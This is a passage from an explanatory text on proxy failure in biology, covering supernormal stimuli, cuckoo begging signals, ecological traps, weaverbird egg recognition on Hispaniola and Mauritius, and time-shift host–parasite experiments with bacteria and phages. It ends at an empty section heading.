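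If the rule were exact, a dummy $k$ times as long as a rival of the same shape would have $k^2$ times the area and would receive a share of

$$\frac{k^2}{k^2+1}$$

of the courtship. A dummy 25% longer than its rival would get 61%, one twice as long 80% and one three times as long 90%. This curve never turns down, but it does flatten, so each further increase in length gains less than the one before. A male that pays a price for growing larger would therefore reach a size at which further growth no longer pays, even though females would still prefer a bigger male. The preference could also have existed long before any male was large enough to benefit from it. If so, males could evolve to be larger without any change in what females prefer.

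### Printed shells

Comparing two dummies at a time reveals only a small part of a preference curve. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* reports a more complete test, with seven options at once. Its subjects were small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika that shelter and breed in empty snail shells. In nature, longer shells are also wider and have larger openings. When the researchers measured 113 wild shells, a single size factor accounted for 90.6% of the variation in these three dimensions. A fish that picks a long shell might therefore be choosing it for its opening.

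To separate the features, the researchers scanned a typical shell, altered the scan on a computer and 3D-printed replicas. One series varied overall size, another only length and a third only the width of the opening. Each ranged from three standard deviations below the wild average to three above, in steps of one standard deviation. A fourth series ranged from shells with holes and broken tips to intact ones.

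The experiment used 80 fish, 20 for each series. Each fish had 20 hours to settle on one of the seven shells, and nearly all took the test four times. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the shells and smoothed the sand so that the next fish couldn't see where the last one had dug. Any set of four choices produces a curve with a highest point, even if the fish chose blindly. The researchers therefore simulated 1,000 fish choosing at random and compared the real curves with the simulated ones.

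On average, the fish's preference curves peaked at 2.6 standard deviations above the wild mean for overall shell size, 2.1 for length and 1.4 for the width of the opening. All three peaks were higher than random choice would produce, and most of the curves were open-ended. The preference for wide openings was weak, because the curves were no steeper than under random choice and the fish accepted just as broad a range of widths. The fish also strongly preferred intact shells, but that curve has a natural end because a shell cannot be more than fully intact.

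These curves hardly extend beyond the natural range. The wild shells averaged 43.2 mm in length with a standard deviation of 5.8 mm, so a shell three standard deviations above average measures 60.6 mm. The longest of the 113 wild shells was 60.0 mm. The researchers call their most extreme replicas ecologically plausible and say that a formal test for supernormal stimuli would need larger ones. The fish's preference was still rising at the edge of the natural range, but it could start to fall soon after.

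The fish in the tanks were also unusually large. Males averaged 36.5 mm and females 30.1 mm, while wild males rarely grow longer than 30 mm and wild females rarely longer than 21 mm. Larger fish had stronger preferences for exaggerated shells, so some of the preference may just be large fish seeking large shelters. But even the largest males could probably have fitted into the average-sized replicas.

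The researchers also printed mirror-image shells. Almost every wild shell of this snail coils to the right, so a left-coiled shell is further than a 60 mm shell from anything the fish or their ancestors had met. Of the 34 fish that chose between a normal shell and a mirror-image one, 28 took the normal shell. A stimulus outside the natural range is therefore attractive only if it differs from the natural one in the right direction.

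In the wild, the fish's open-ended preference for larger shells probably does little harm. If shell lengths follow a normal distribution, only about one shell in 740 is more than three standard deviations longer than average, so most fish will never get the chance to choose one. The preference would lead fish out of the natural range only if someone supplied larger shells or the fish could search through far more shells. Because the snails are dead, no exploiter can have produced the preference.

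### The cuckoo's red mouth

A common cuckoo chick benefits from its hosts' responses. Within hours of hatching, it pushes their eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, and it grows to six times their weight. The chick's open mouth is a much brighter red than those of the hosts' own young, and biologists often supposed that this colour was a supernormal stimulus the hosts could not resist.

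In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, Nobel, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested whether hosts give more food to chicks with redder mouths. They artificially reddened the mouths of some of the hosts' own chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these chicks no more food than the control chicks in the same nest. When the researchers changed the mouth colour of whole broods of reed warblers in a second test, the parents did not change how much they fed them.

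The second test matters more here because a cuckoo has no nestmates left to compete with and needs its hosts to bring more food in total. The first test shows how parents divide food among chicks. Both tests suggest that redness does not affect how reed warblers feed chicks. For robins and dunnocks, the evidence covers only the division of food within a nest. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that the red mouth evolved to exploit these three hosts.

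However, the mouths were redder to human eyes, and birds can also see ultraviolet light. In *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) object that the earlier experiments did not account for how birds see colour. If a reddened mouth did not match a cuckoo's in the ultraviolet, the experiment may have changed a feature that parents ignore but not the one they respond to.

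Tanaka and colleagues studied Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, which has a mouth-coloured patch of bare skin on each wing. Earlier work had shown that this patch induces hosts to feed the cuckoo. The team calculated how strongly the colours of hawk-cuckoo chicks and host chicks would stimulate the light-sensitive cells in a bird's eye. The cuckoo's signals, especially the wing patch, were more visible than the host chicks' signals, and they differed in hue mainly because they reflected more ultraviolet.

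These calculations show that the hosts could see an exaggerated signal, but Tanaka and colleagues say that an experiment is still needed to test whether it makes them bring more food. Starlings, whose nestlings colour their mouths with oil from their preen glands, provide some indirect support. *Made-up mouths with preen oil reveal genetic and phenotypic conditions* reports that parents preferred to feed nestlings whose mouths reflected more ultraviolet, even after the researchers allowed for body weight. But they did not assign the colours at random, so the favoured nestlings may have differed in other ways.

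*Ejecting chick cheats*, a review of how hosts recognize foreign chicks, points out that the feature people find most striking may not be the one a bird uses. A flat response curve is therefore evidence only about the feature that the experimenter varied. The results with reddened mouths are good evidence against a preference for redness in these hosts, but they do not rule out a preference for some other property of a cuckoo's mouth.

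### The cuckoo's calls

Reed warblers feed a single cuckoo chick as often as a whole brood of their own. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) first tested whether the chick's size alone explained this. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as large as a cuckoo chick. The parents fed it only about as often as they would feed a single reed warbler chick.

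The chicks sounded very different, however. A lone reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood about 3.6 times. A single cuckoo chick calls 5.6 times a second, while the blackbird and thrush chicks called only about once a second. Davies and colleagues then put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick and played recordings of either a cuckoo chick or a brood of reed warblers. With either recording, the parents fed the chick as often as they would have fed a cuckoo.

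To test whether any extra sound would increase feeding, the researchers also played recordings beside normal reed warbler broods. The parents brought more food when they heard the calls of a cuckoo or a brood, but not when they heard those of a single reed warbler chick. The result therefore depends on what the parents hear and not just on extra noise.

Reed warbler parents bring a cuckoo chick about as much food as they would bring an ordinary brood, so their response is not supernormal in the way the gulls' was. *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) showed that the parents combine what they see with what they hear when deciding how much food to bring. The cuckoo has only one mouth to show, and it makes up for this by calling faster than a brood does. An investigator would therefore judge the stimulus exaggerated from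 the calls alone but weak from the number of open mouths alone.

The first paper says that the calls mimic a brood, while the second says that the cuckoo succeeds by relying on its hosts' existing sensory tendencies, not by mimicry. If a chick needs unusually rapid calls to make up for having only one mouth, it is slightly puzzling that a recording of an ordinary brood worked just as well for a lone blackbird or thrush. These chicks were also calling about once a second themselves, which may have made up some of the difference.

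The hosts' own chicks could in principle exploit the same response. One possible reason they don't is that a chick in a brood of four would bear the full burden of calling faster but share the extra food with three siblings. The parents' response curve would be the same for a cuckoo, but a cuckoo is alone in the nest and keeps all the extra food.

### Birds that the cuckoo rarely uses

Other species respond to parasites' calls in different ways. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, barn swallows did not feed their nestlings more when they heard cuckoo calls. The paper cites earlier playbacks of the calls of shiny cowbirds, which also leave their chicks to other species. House wrens, which are hosts of this cowbird, fed their nestlings more when they heard the calls, but so did great tits, which are not hosts. Great tits cannot have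 acquired this response through contact with shiny cowbirds, and the cowbirds gain nothing from it, although they could exploit it.

Male swallows fed their chicks less when they heard cuckoos reared by either oriental reed warblers or swallows, and females did so only when they heard cuckoos reared by warblers. In the same area, cuckoos had laid in 62 of 373 warbler nests. An earlier survey found no cuckoo eggs or chicks in 349 swallow nests, and later observers found about one case a year. Cuckoo calls that suit a common host may therefore work badly on a rare one.

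The experiment has weaknesses, though. The hour without playback always came first, the cuckoo recordings were somewhat quieter than the swallow recordings, and all the calls of swallow-reared cuckoos came from one chick recorded on a phone. The calls of swallow nestlings, which should have increased feeding if playback worked, had no consistent effect on males. So the results are fairly convincing evidence that cuckoo calls don't increase feeding by swallows in this setting, but much weaker evidence that swallows recognize the calls and hold back food because of them.

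### Exploitation without exaggeration

Most brood parasites may not exaggerate their begging calls. *Coevolution of acoustical communication between obligate avian brood parasites and their hosts* counts 31 parasitic species whose chicks mimic the begging calls of host young, and only 6 with reports of supernormal begging. Part of the difference arises because researchers have studied mimicry more, publishing 47 papers on it and 15 on exaggeration. But even this rough count shows that many parasites succeed with an ordinary signal.

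*Vidua* finches lay their eggs in the nests of other finches, where their chicks grow up alongside the hosts' own. Davies describes how the young parasites copy the mouth patterns and colours of the host chicks. An experimenter who tested these hosts with ever larger or brighter mouth markings might find a flat or peaked response curve and conclude that nothing was exploiting them. That conclusion would be wrong, because the parasites get fed by matching the proxy's natural value.

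A response curve is therefore poor evidence for or against exploitation. An open-ended curve shows a vulnerability but not what, if anything, exploited it, and the cichlids have such a curve without any exploiter. A curve that is flat or peaked for one feature shows only that the animal can't be exploited by exaggerating that feature.

The playbacks show that the cuckoo gains food by calling as it does, which is half of the evidence needed to call it an exploiter. Cuckoos reared by dunnocks call differently from cuckoos reared by reed warblers. To test whether this difference is fixed at birth, experimenters moved chicks from reed warbler nests into dunnock nests. They found that individual cuckoos adjust their calls to their hosts through experience, and that this adjustment increases how much the hosts feed them.

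A present-day experiment cannot show whether the parasite changed the hosts' response or the response already existed. Researchers can address this by comparing populations that have lived with the parasite to populations that have not, as they have done with weaverbird eggs.

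## Field comparisons with and without an exploiter

Proxy failure can occur when no exploiter benefits from it. Ecologists have studied such failures closely because they can endanger rare animals.

### How to show that an animal is in a trap

Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, set out the evidence needed to show an ecological trap, which is an evolutionary trap involving the choice of habitat. The animals must prefer the poor habitat, or at least like it as much as a better one within reach. The investigator must measure a difference between the two habitats in survival, breeding success or a reasonable substitute. The animals that settle in the preferred habitat must be the ones that do worse. Robertson et al. use "evolutionary trap" to cover traps that involve mates and food as well as habitats.

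A trap can arise because a habitat becomes more attractive, becomes worse, or both. In one of Robertson and Hutto's hypothetical cases, a bird settles where the leaves are fresh and green, which normally means plenty of insects later in the season. If foresters spray part of the wood with insecticide, the bird will choose the sprayed part as readily as the rest and then go hungry. In another case, an animal judges habitat by shrub density, and a planting programme raises the density at a poor site above any natural level. The planted site is a supernormal stimulus, but the failure is still an environmental shift, because the planting changed the signal and the animal is choosing no more strictly than before.

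Preference is hard to establish because animals do not always live where they would choose to. Dominant birds may drive weaker ones out of the best habitat, so a poor habitat can fill with birds that would rather be elsewhere. Field workers can infer preference from which sites migrants occupy first, where dominant animals live, which sites individuals return to, and which sites stay full when numbers fall. Each of these patterns can have other causes, so Robertson and Hutto recommend choice experiments where feasible. They searched studies published between 1969 and 2005, found only a few solid examples of ecological traps, and concluded that such traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

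None of these criteria depends on whether an exploiter benefits. Robertson and Hutto list brood parasitism among the sudden changes that can create a trap, so a cuckoo's host could meet all three.

### Beetles on beer bottles

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the females, but much larger, and had small bumps that reflected light rather like a female's wing cases. Males get no offspring from these attempts, and brewers don't benefit from them.

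The bottle is both a new object and an exaggerated signal, and the observation alone cannot show how much each contributes. Counting the males attracted to glass dummies of increasing size, starting at that of an ordinary female, could separate the two effects. If the smallest dummies attracted as many males as the bottles did, the beetles would be failing to tell glass from a female, and the bottle's size would be irrelevant. If larger dummies attracted more males, the exaggerated size would be making that failure worse. The experimenter should also offer real females alongside the dummies, because a male that mounts a bottle when no female is nearby may not prefer bottles to females.

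Some roads and buildings reflect polarized light more strongly than streams do, so aquatic insects lay eggs on them, and the eggs die. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection and subsequent growth* calls these cases perhaps the most compelling examples of ecological traps. Here too an artificial object exaggerates a natural signal, and nobody benefits when the insects respond to it.

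### A suspected trap in Florida

The Everglade snail kite is an endangered bird of prey that historically ate almost nothing but one species of native apple snail. A larger exotic snail has invaded its wetlands, and kites now eat many of them. Biologists suspected an evolutionary trap because kites drop large snails more often and take longer to extract the meat, and young birds gain less energy from them. First-year survival limits the growth of the kite population, so a harmful preference in young birds could seriously harm the population.

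However, the only evidence that kites preferred the exotic snails was that they often ate them, and exotic snails can be far more abundant than native ones. Wilcox and Fletcher (2016), in *Experimental Test of Preferences for an Invasive Prey by an Endangered Predator*, therefore offered wild kites equal numbers of each. They placed two trays, each holding four live snails, just below the water's surface near a perch where kites regularly fed, and recorded which snails the bird took. In 25 trials, one tray held native snails and the other exotic ones. In another 39, both held exotic snails, but of different sizes.

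When kites could choose between the species, 13 took a native snail first and 12 took an exotic one. In the trials with only exotic snails, they preferred medium-sized ones (about 50 to 65 mm long). Large native snails are also this size, whereas the invasion has added snails longer than 75 mm. The kites' response to size therefore peaks within the natural range. Wilcox and Fletcher conclude that kites eat exotic snails because there are so many of them, and that the experiment refutes the idea of a trap.

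The result for size supports this conclusion better than the result for species does. With 25 choices, a split of 13 to 12 is compatible with a true preference for the exotic snail of about 28% to 69%. Even an equal preference could indicate a trap by Robertson and Hutto's criteria if the exotic snail is the worse food. The native snail contains about 40% more energy per gram of dry meat. But the expected harm came mainly from large snails, and the kites did not prefer those. Wilcox and Fletcher found no sign that the birds' age affected their choice of size, although the trials may have included too few young kites to detect a difference.

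Kites in the northern lakes, where the exotic snail had been established since 2004, showed a stronger preference for snails of 40 to 55 mm than kites in the Everglades, where the snail had recently arrived. The northern birds may have learned to avoid large snails. If so, a kite population might be fooled by the new prey only at first, and the test's result would depend on when researchers ran it. But the snail sizes offered also differed between the regions, because the researchers could only use snails they had collected locally.

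The trials tested birds hunting from perches and did not test how kites choose a wetland. A kite that avoids large snails on a tray might still settle in a marsh full of them. Evidence on breeding and survival would be relevant here. Wilcox and Fletcher cite a 2016 study by Cattau and colleagues, which reported that the net result of the invasion's opposing effects on the kites was population growth.

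### Criteria for an evolutionary mismatch

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they attribute a disease to the difference between modern life and the conditions in which humans evolved. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, give three criteria for such a mismatch. The condition must be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one. It must be attributable to a specific difference between the two environments. And researchers must find the biological mechanism by which that difference causes it.

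The third criterion leads to a genetic test. Suppose $G$ is 1 for people who carry a certain gene variant and 0 for everyone else, and $E$ is 1 in the new environment and 0 in one closer to the ancestral environment. A simple model of disease risk is

$$\text{risk} = b_0 + b_G G + b_E E + b_{GE}\,GE$$

The variant changes risk by $b_G$ in the old environment and by $b_G + b_{GE}$ in the new one. If $b_{GE}$ is not zero, the variant's effect depends on the environment, which geneticists call a gene-by-environment interaction. In the clearest case of mismatch, $b_G$ is negative and $b_G + b_{GE}$ is positive, so a variant that used to lower the risk of illness now raises it. The variant should also show signs of past selection. Lea and colleagues also allow for a pattern in which two variants had similar effects in the old environment but one became harmful in the new one.

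An interaction alone is weaker evidence, because $b_{GE}$ is also nonzero for a variant that was slightly harmful in the old environment and is very harmful in the new one. Selection never favoured such a variant.

Lea and colleagues found only a handful of clear genetic cases. In one, variants of the gene *APOL1* that are common in African populations protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, but raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans. A variant of *CREBRF* found in Samoans is a less clear case. It shows signs of past selection and is associated with a 1.3-fold increase in the risk of obesity, but also with a 1.6-fold decrease in the risk of type 2 diabetes.

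A *Correction* (October 2025) replaced the article's Box 1, where Lea and colleagues define gene-by-environment interactions and related terms, but did not change the three criteria. The box also explains that the test cannot examine the genes on which selection acted most completely, because when everyone carries a variant, there is nobody to compare them with. Researchers also cannot study the old environment directly, so they have to use present-day groups that live by hunting, herding or small-scale farming as imperfect stand-ins.

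A condition can meet all three criteria without any proxy having failed. For example, people with a harmful *APOL1* variant aren't following a misleading signal. Neither these criteria nor the trap criteria cover whether anyone benefits. To measure an exploiter's effect, researchers need to compare cases with and without one.

### Weaverbirds without cuckoos

The diederik cuckoo exploits the village weaver, a songbird of sub-Saharan Africa, by laying eggs in its nests that mimic the weaver's own. A female weaver cannot see which bird laid an egg, so she judges each egg by its colour and spotting and throws out those that look different from hers. Her goal is to raise her own young, and an egg's resemblance to her own is the proxy.

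The eggs in one African weaver's clutch look alike but differ from those of other females. This makes the proxy more reliable, because a cuckoo egg that matches one clutch will look foreign in many other nests.

People have taken village weavers to two places without egg-mimicking parasites. Birds from West Africa reached Hispaniola more than two centuries ago, and birds from southern Africa reached Mauritius in 1886. At about 1.9 years per generation, the Hispaniolan birds had lived without cuckoos for more than 100 generations by the time of the studies, and the Mauritian birds for about 60. *Evolution of bird eggs in the absence of cuckoo parasitism* (Lahti, 2005) used the two introductions to test whether the cuckoo had been maintaining the eggs' appearance.

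On both islands, the eggs within a clutch had become more varied, while the eggs of different females had become more alike. Both changes were proportional to the time since each population left Africa. On Hispaniola, two egg colours that are common in Africa, off-white and a very pale blue-green, were missing, and a third was rare. More varied clutches would help a cuckoo because a wider range of foreign eggs will pass as part of the clutch, and greater similarity between females would help because one kind of cuckoo egg will pass in more nests.

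Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism*, tested whether the birds had also become worse at recognizing foreign eggs, using almost 400 nests in The Gambia, South Africa, Hispaniola and Mauritius. At each nest, he swapped one egg for an egg from another weaver, and usually checked about two days later whether it was still there. The weaver eggs stood in for the eggs of a cuckoo that had evolved to mimic the local population. To check that handling alone did not cause rejection, he marked the birds' own eggs and put them back at other nests, and the birds kept all their eggs in 43 of the 45 nests that survived.

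When he used ordinary local eggs that visibly differed from the host's, African birds rejected more of them:

| Population | Eggs rejected | Eggs tested |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa (source of the Mauritian birds) | 65% | 42 |
| Mauritius | 55% | 32 |
| The Gambia (source of the Hispaniolan birds) | 55% | 38 |
| Hispaniola | 15% | 20 |

The drop on Hispaniola is too large to attribute to chance, but the one on Mauritius could be due to chance. The Hispaniolan drop does not necessarily mean that weavers there had lost much of their ability to recognize foreign eggs.

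But rejection can fall for another reason. Let $d$ be the difference in appearance between the foreign egg and the host's own, and let $p$ be the probability that the host rejects it. A standard model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,d$$

Here $a$ and $b$ describe the bird, and $d$ describes the eggs. With the invented values $a = -2$ and $b = 1$, a bird will reject 55% of eggs that differ from hers by 2.2 units and 15% of eggs that differ by 0.27 units. A bird with the same eyesight could therefore produce both the Gambian and the Hispaniolan rates if island eggs differed less from one another.

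To separate the two explanations, Lahti had to test island birds with eggs as different from their own as those African birds encounter. He searched the islands for unusual eggs, carried South African eggs to Mauritius, and painted 71 eggs on Hispaniola, some in the colours that had disappeared there. He also measured $d$ from the most similar egg in the host's clutch, so that the greater variety of island clutches would affect the result less.

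With these controls, all four populations followed roughly the same curve. Each unit of difference in brightness, on a scale from about −1 to 4, multiplied the odds of rejection by 1.88. Lahti found that neither island population differed significantly from its source in how the birds responded to a given difference. The island birds rejected fewer foreign eggs because their own eggs no longer provided as much information. They had not detectably lost the ability to recognize foreign eggs.

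An experiment of this size should have detected a large loss of ability on Hispaniola. The nonsignificant difference does not rule out a smaller change, however, and the model predicted individual rejections only moderately well. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes in a cuckoo* reports the same pattern in its title for a cuckoo host breeding without parasitism.

Lahti suggests two reasons why recognition might persist without the cuckoo. A bird that never finds a foreign egg never uses the ability, so keeping it may do little harm. Recognition may also depend on the same parts of the brain as other skills the birds still need. Weavers on the islands might also lay in each other's nests, which would keep recognition useful. Lahti thinks this is unlikely to be important because it should have preserved the distinctive eggs as well.

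This result complicates the diagnosis of an exploiter. An investigator who tested only the island birds' recognition would find a well-developed defence and might look for a cuckoo that has been absent for a hundred generations. The birds' eggs are better evidence of the cuckoo's absence than their behaviour is.

### The arrival of the cowbird

In the early 1970s a different parasite, the shiny cowbird, reached Hispaniola. If the weavers' defences depend on parasites, they should have strengthened again.

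For a time, Hispaniolan weavers seemed to have regained their defences against foreign eggs. Cruz and Wiley (1989), in *The decline of an adaptation in the absence of a presumed selection*, reported that the weavers accepted most foreign eggs in experiments run between 1974 and 1982. When Robert and Sorci ran similar experiments in 1998, the birds rejected two-thirds of eggs that differed from their own. Robert and Sorci proposed that the cowbird had caused this recovery in just 16 years.

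Lahti's 2001 experiments on Hispaniola provided a check. He analysed one subset of his results by criteria close to those of Cruz and Wiley, and another by criteria close to those of Robert and Sorci.

| Study | Similar eggs rejected | Different eggs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Wiley, 1974–1982 | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| Lahti, 2001, by Cruz and Wiley's criteria | 6.6% | 15.0% |
| Robert and Sorci, 1998 | 16.0% | 67.5% |
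| Lahti, 2001, by Robert and Sorci's criteria | 8.8% | 64.3% |

The same population in the same season could appear to accept or reject foreign eggs, depending on the criteria. Cruz and Wiley used foreign eggs of roughly average colour, which rarely differed much from the host's. Robert and Sorci used eggs that covered more of the island's variation. The apparent recovery was therefore probably an artefact of the choice of eggs.

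That explanation works less well for cowbird eggs than for weaver eggs. Cowbird eggs are white with spots and look nothing like any weaver egg on the island, so the choice of test egg should matter much less. Cruz and Wiley had found that weavers rejected few cowbird eggs. But in a broader regional study between 1999 and 2002, *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism*, Cruz, Prather and colleagues (2008) found that weavers rejected 85.3% of them, and more in areas where the researchers had seen cowbirds. They suggest that individual weavers may adjust their behaviour, rejecting eggs more readily where parasites are present.

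Both findings can be right. A cowbird egg is easy to recognize, but a bird that recognizes one may still leave it in the nest if removing it is difficult or might break her own eggs. In Lahti's experiment, Gambian weavers that threw out a foreign egg also lost one of their own in 41% of cases, compared with 6% on Hispaniola. The birds' willingness to act could have changed after the cowbird arrived even if their ability to recognize eggs did not. However, the regional pattern is a correlation, and places with many cowbirds may differ in other ways from places with few.

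The cowbird is also a poor substitute for the cuckoo. Cruz and Wiley found that it reduced the weavers' nesting success, but its eggs do not mimic the weavers' eggs, so it puts little pressure on them to lay more uniform or more distinctive eggs. A true reversal of the original change would require introducing an egg-mimicking cuckoo to an island, and nobody is likely to do that as an experiment.

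### What else differed between Africa and the islands

The islands differed from Africa in many ways besides the cuckoo's absence. Introduced populations often descend from few birds, and a small group carries only part of its source population's variety. This *founder effect* could by itself have made the eggs of different females more alike on both islands.

A founder effect explains the greater variation within clutches less well, because there is no obvious reason why a small founding group should lay less consistent eggs. It could still happen by chance. If a founder effect were as likely to raise variation within clutches as to lower it, both islands would show an increase one time in four. The case for the cuckoo explanation is stronger than that figure suggests, because the changes were larger on the island where the birds had lived longer, whereas a founder effect should appear at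 the start. Even so, two islands are a very small sample.

Sunlight is a more specific alternative explanation. Lahti (2008), in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color in Accordance with Solar*, proposes that blue-green pigment protects weaver embryos from the sun. Eggs on both islands had become a more intense blue-green than those of their source populations. Of the two African populations, the one with the sunnier nesting climate also had the more intensely coloured eggs. Selection for sun protection could make different females on an island lay eggs of more similar colour, even if the loss of the cuckoo had no direct effect.

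Lahti combines the two explanations and proposes that the cuckoo favours variety while it is present, and that the eggs can adapt to the sun once it is gone. Sunlight alone does not easily explain why eggs within a clutch became less alike, since they all lie in the same nest.

Weather also affected the rejection experiments. South African weavers relied less on brightness than the other populations did, and Lahti started 61% of the experiments there under cloud or rain, compared with none on Mauritius. Differences in brightness are probably harder to see in dull light. Someone comparing the two countries without accounting for weather might have mistaken its effect for an evolved change in the birds.

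Comparing species that live in the same place controls for climate. *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures with elevated information* examines the eggs of 11 weaver species and 11 warbler species from a small area of southern Zambia. Seven of the weavers are hosts of the diederik cuckoo, and five of the warblers are hosts of the cuckoo finch. The parasitized species' eggs carry more identifying information. Neither regional differences in sunlight nor founder effects on islands can explain that result.

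A later analysis of 806 clutches from the same area, *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, found that hosts strengthen one or the other of these defences. A researcher who measured only one could therefore miss a host's response to its parasite. The Zambian studies compared different species in one place, so differences in ancestry, diet or nests could also have affected the results. Lahti's island comparison avoids this weakness because it used populations of one species in different places. Both designs support the conclusion that parasites shape their hosts' eggs, and a confounder that could explain one result would usually not explain the other.

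## Experiments that pit each side against past and future opponents

Biologists use time-shift experiments to study whether two species are still adapting to each other. Comparing birds that live with and without a cuckoo can show what the cuckoo does to its hosts, but not whether that adaptation is continuing.

The experimenter must be able to revive earlier generations of both sides. Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015), in *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, mention natural stores of seeds, eggs and spores as well as frozen material. Many of these experiments use bacteria and *phages*, the viruses that infect them, because both breed quickly and many survive freezing. The experimenter lets the two live together and freezes samples of each at regular intervals, then thaws them all at the end and tests every sample of bacteria against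 every sample of phages under the same conditions. The usual test is to put a drop of phages on a layer of bacteria and look for a clear spot where the bacteria have died. The infection rate is the share of pairings that produce a clear spot.

These experiments show counter-adaptation in a simple form, with controls that nobody could impose on wild cuckoos. They don't show a proxy failing, because a bacterium doesn't follow a proxy the way a weaverbird does when it judges eggs by colour.

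### Why opponents from the same date can hide an arms race

Suppose an experimenter stores hosts and parasites in three successive months and then tests every combination. The table gives invented infection rates, in percent.

| | Parasites from month 1 | Parasites from month 2 | Parasites from month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts from month 1 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Hosts from month 2 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
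| Hosts from month 3 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Someone who only tested hosts against parasites from the same month would get the diagonal of this table, which is 50% every time, and might conclude that neither side was changing. But parasites from month 3 infect 90% of the hosts from month 1, and parasites from month 1 infect only 10% of the hosts from month 3. Both sides have changed a great deal. If $p$ is the parasites' month and $h$ is the hosts' month, every entry follows

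$$\text{infection rate} = 50 + 20\,(p - h)$$

Each month, the parasites' improvement raises the rate for contemporary pairs by 20 points and the hosts' improvement lowers it by 20, so the rate stays constant, as it does whenever $p = h$. If the hosts improved by only 15 points a month, the rate would rise by 5 points a month. Testing contemporary pairs therefore measures only the difference between the two sides' speeds of improvement.

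### How to read the results

To interpret such a table, the experimenter picks one sample of hosts and follows its infection rate as the parasites get more recent. These are three invented results for the hosts from month 2:

| Pattern | Parasites from month 1 | Parasites from month 2 | Parasites from month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Fluctuating selection | 30 | 50 | 30 |
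| No dependence on date | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A steady rise indicates an arms race, in which each side keeps its old adaptations and adds new ones. A rise followed by a fall indicates *fluctuating selection*, in which parasites do well against whichever hosts are common at the time. Rare hosts then have an advantage and multiply until the parasites adapt to them. The peak need not fall on the present. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) explains that parasites should do best against contemporary hosts if they adapt faster than the hosts, and worst if the hosts adapt faster.

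If parasites from different dates infect the hosts equally well, the parasites have probably not adapted to these hosts. The experimenter also has to hold the parasites fixed and vary the hosts' date, because reciprocal adaptation requires both sides to change. If later parasites infect more hosts but hosts from every date are equally vulnerable, only the parasites have been adapting. Any process that keeps optimizing against a fixed target, such as a grader that developers never update, should produce the same pattern.

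### Bacteria and phages in the laboratory

According to the review *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, early laboratory contests between bacteria and phages lasted only half a cycle to one and a half cycles. In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve a new form of resistance, and then a phage evolves that overcomes it. The contests ended when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome.

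*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, another review, describes how Buckling and Rainey found an arms race between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phages, in which the bacteria resisted more and more phages and the phages infected more and more bacteria. Hall and colleagues later ran the same system for longer and found that the arms race gave way to fluctuating selection. Some of their populations contained phages that could infect every host, and some contained bacteria that could resist every phage, so useful mutations had not run out. The review attributes the change to the growing loss of fitness that came with resisting or infecting every opponent.

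Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum*, found a similar change from an arms race to fluctuating selection in a bacterium that causes food poisoning. They grew it with a phage for 60 days, moving 1% of the culture to fresh broth every two days. Every four days they isolated ten bacteria and ten phages, for a total of 150 of each and 22,500 pairings to test. The experiment also identified one way resistance can put the bacterium at a disadvantage. The phage attaches to a surface protein that the bacterium uses to take up vitamin B12, and bacteria without this protein competed less well. Mutations in the gene for the protein were more frequent during the arms race than afterwards.

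These results make a short series hard to interpret. If infection rates follow an eight-month cycle, an experimenter who tests hosts from month 2 against parasites from months 1, 2 and 3 might find rates of 29%, 50% and 71%, which is almost exactly the escalation pattern. Parasites from the next four months, which the experimenter did not test, would infect 80%, 71%, 50% and 29%. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, warn that fluctuating selection can look directional over short periods. Experimenters rarely know in advance how long a cycle would take, so a steady rise is evidence of escalation only over the dates tested.

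A steady rise can also come from adaptation to general conditions. Bacteria in a flask might gradually become hardier, and so more difficult for any phage to infect, while the phages become better at surviving in broth. Neither side would be responding to the other, yet the results could match the three-by-three table above. A peak at a particular date is harder to explain this way, because general hardiness should help against opponents from every date.

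To check for this, experimenters also let each side evolve without the other. Zhao and colleagues kept a culture without phages. *Osmotic conditions shape fitness gains and resistance mechanisms* describes a more complete design with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the phage T4. For 36 days, the researchers grew some bacteria alone and some with the phage. They also moved some phages into a fresh culture of the original bacteria every day, so these phages could adapt but their hosts could not. Any change that appears only when the two evolve together is unlikely to be caused by conditions in the flask.

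### The same contest on horse chestnut leaves

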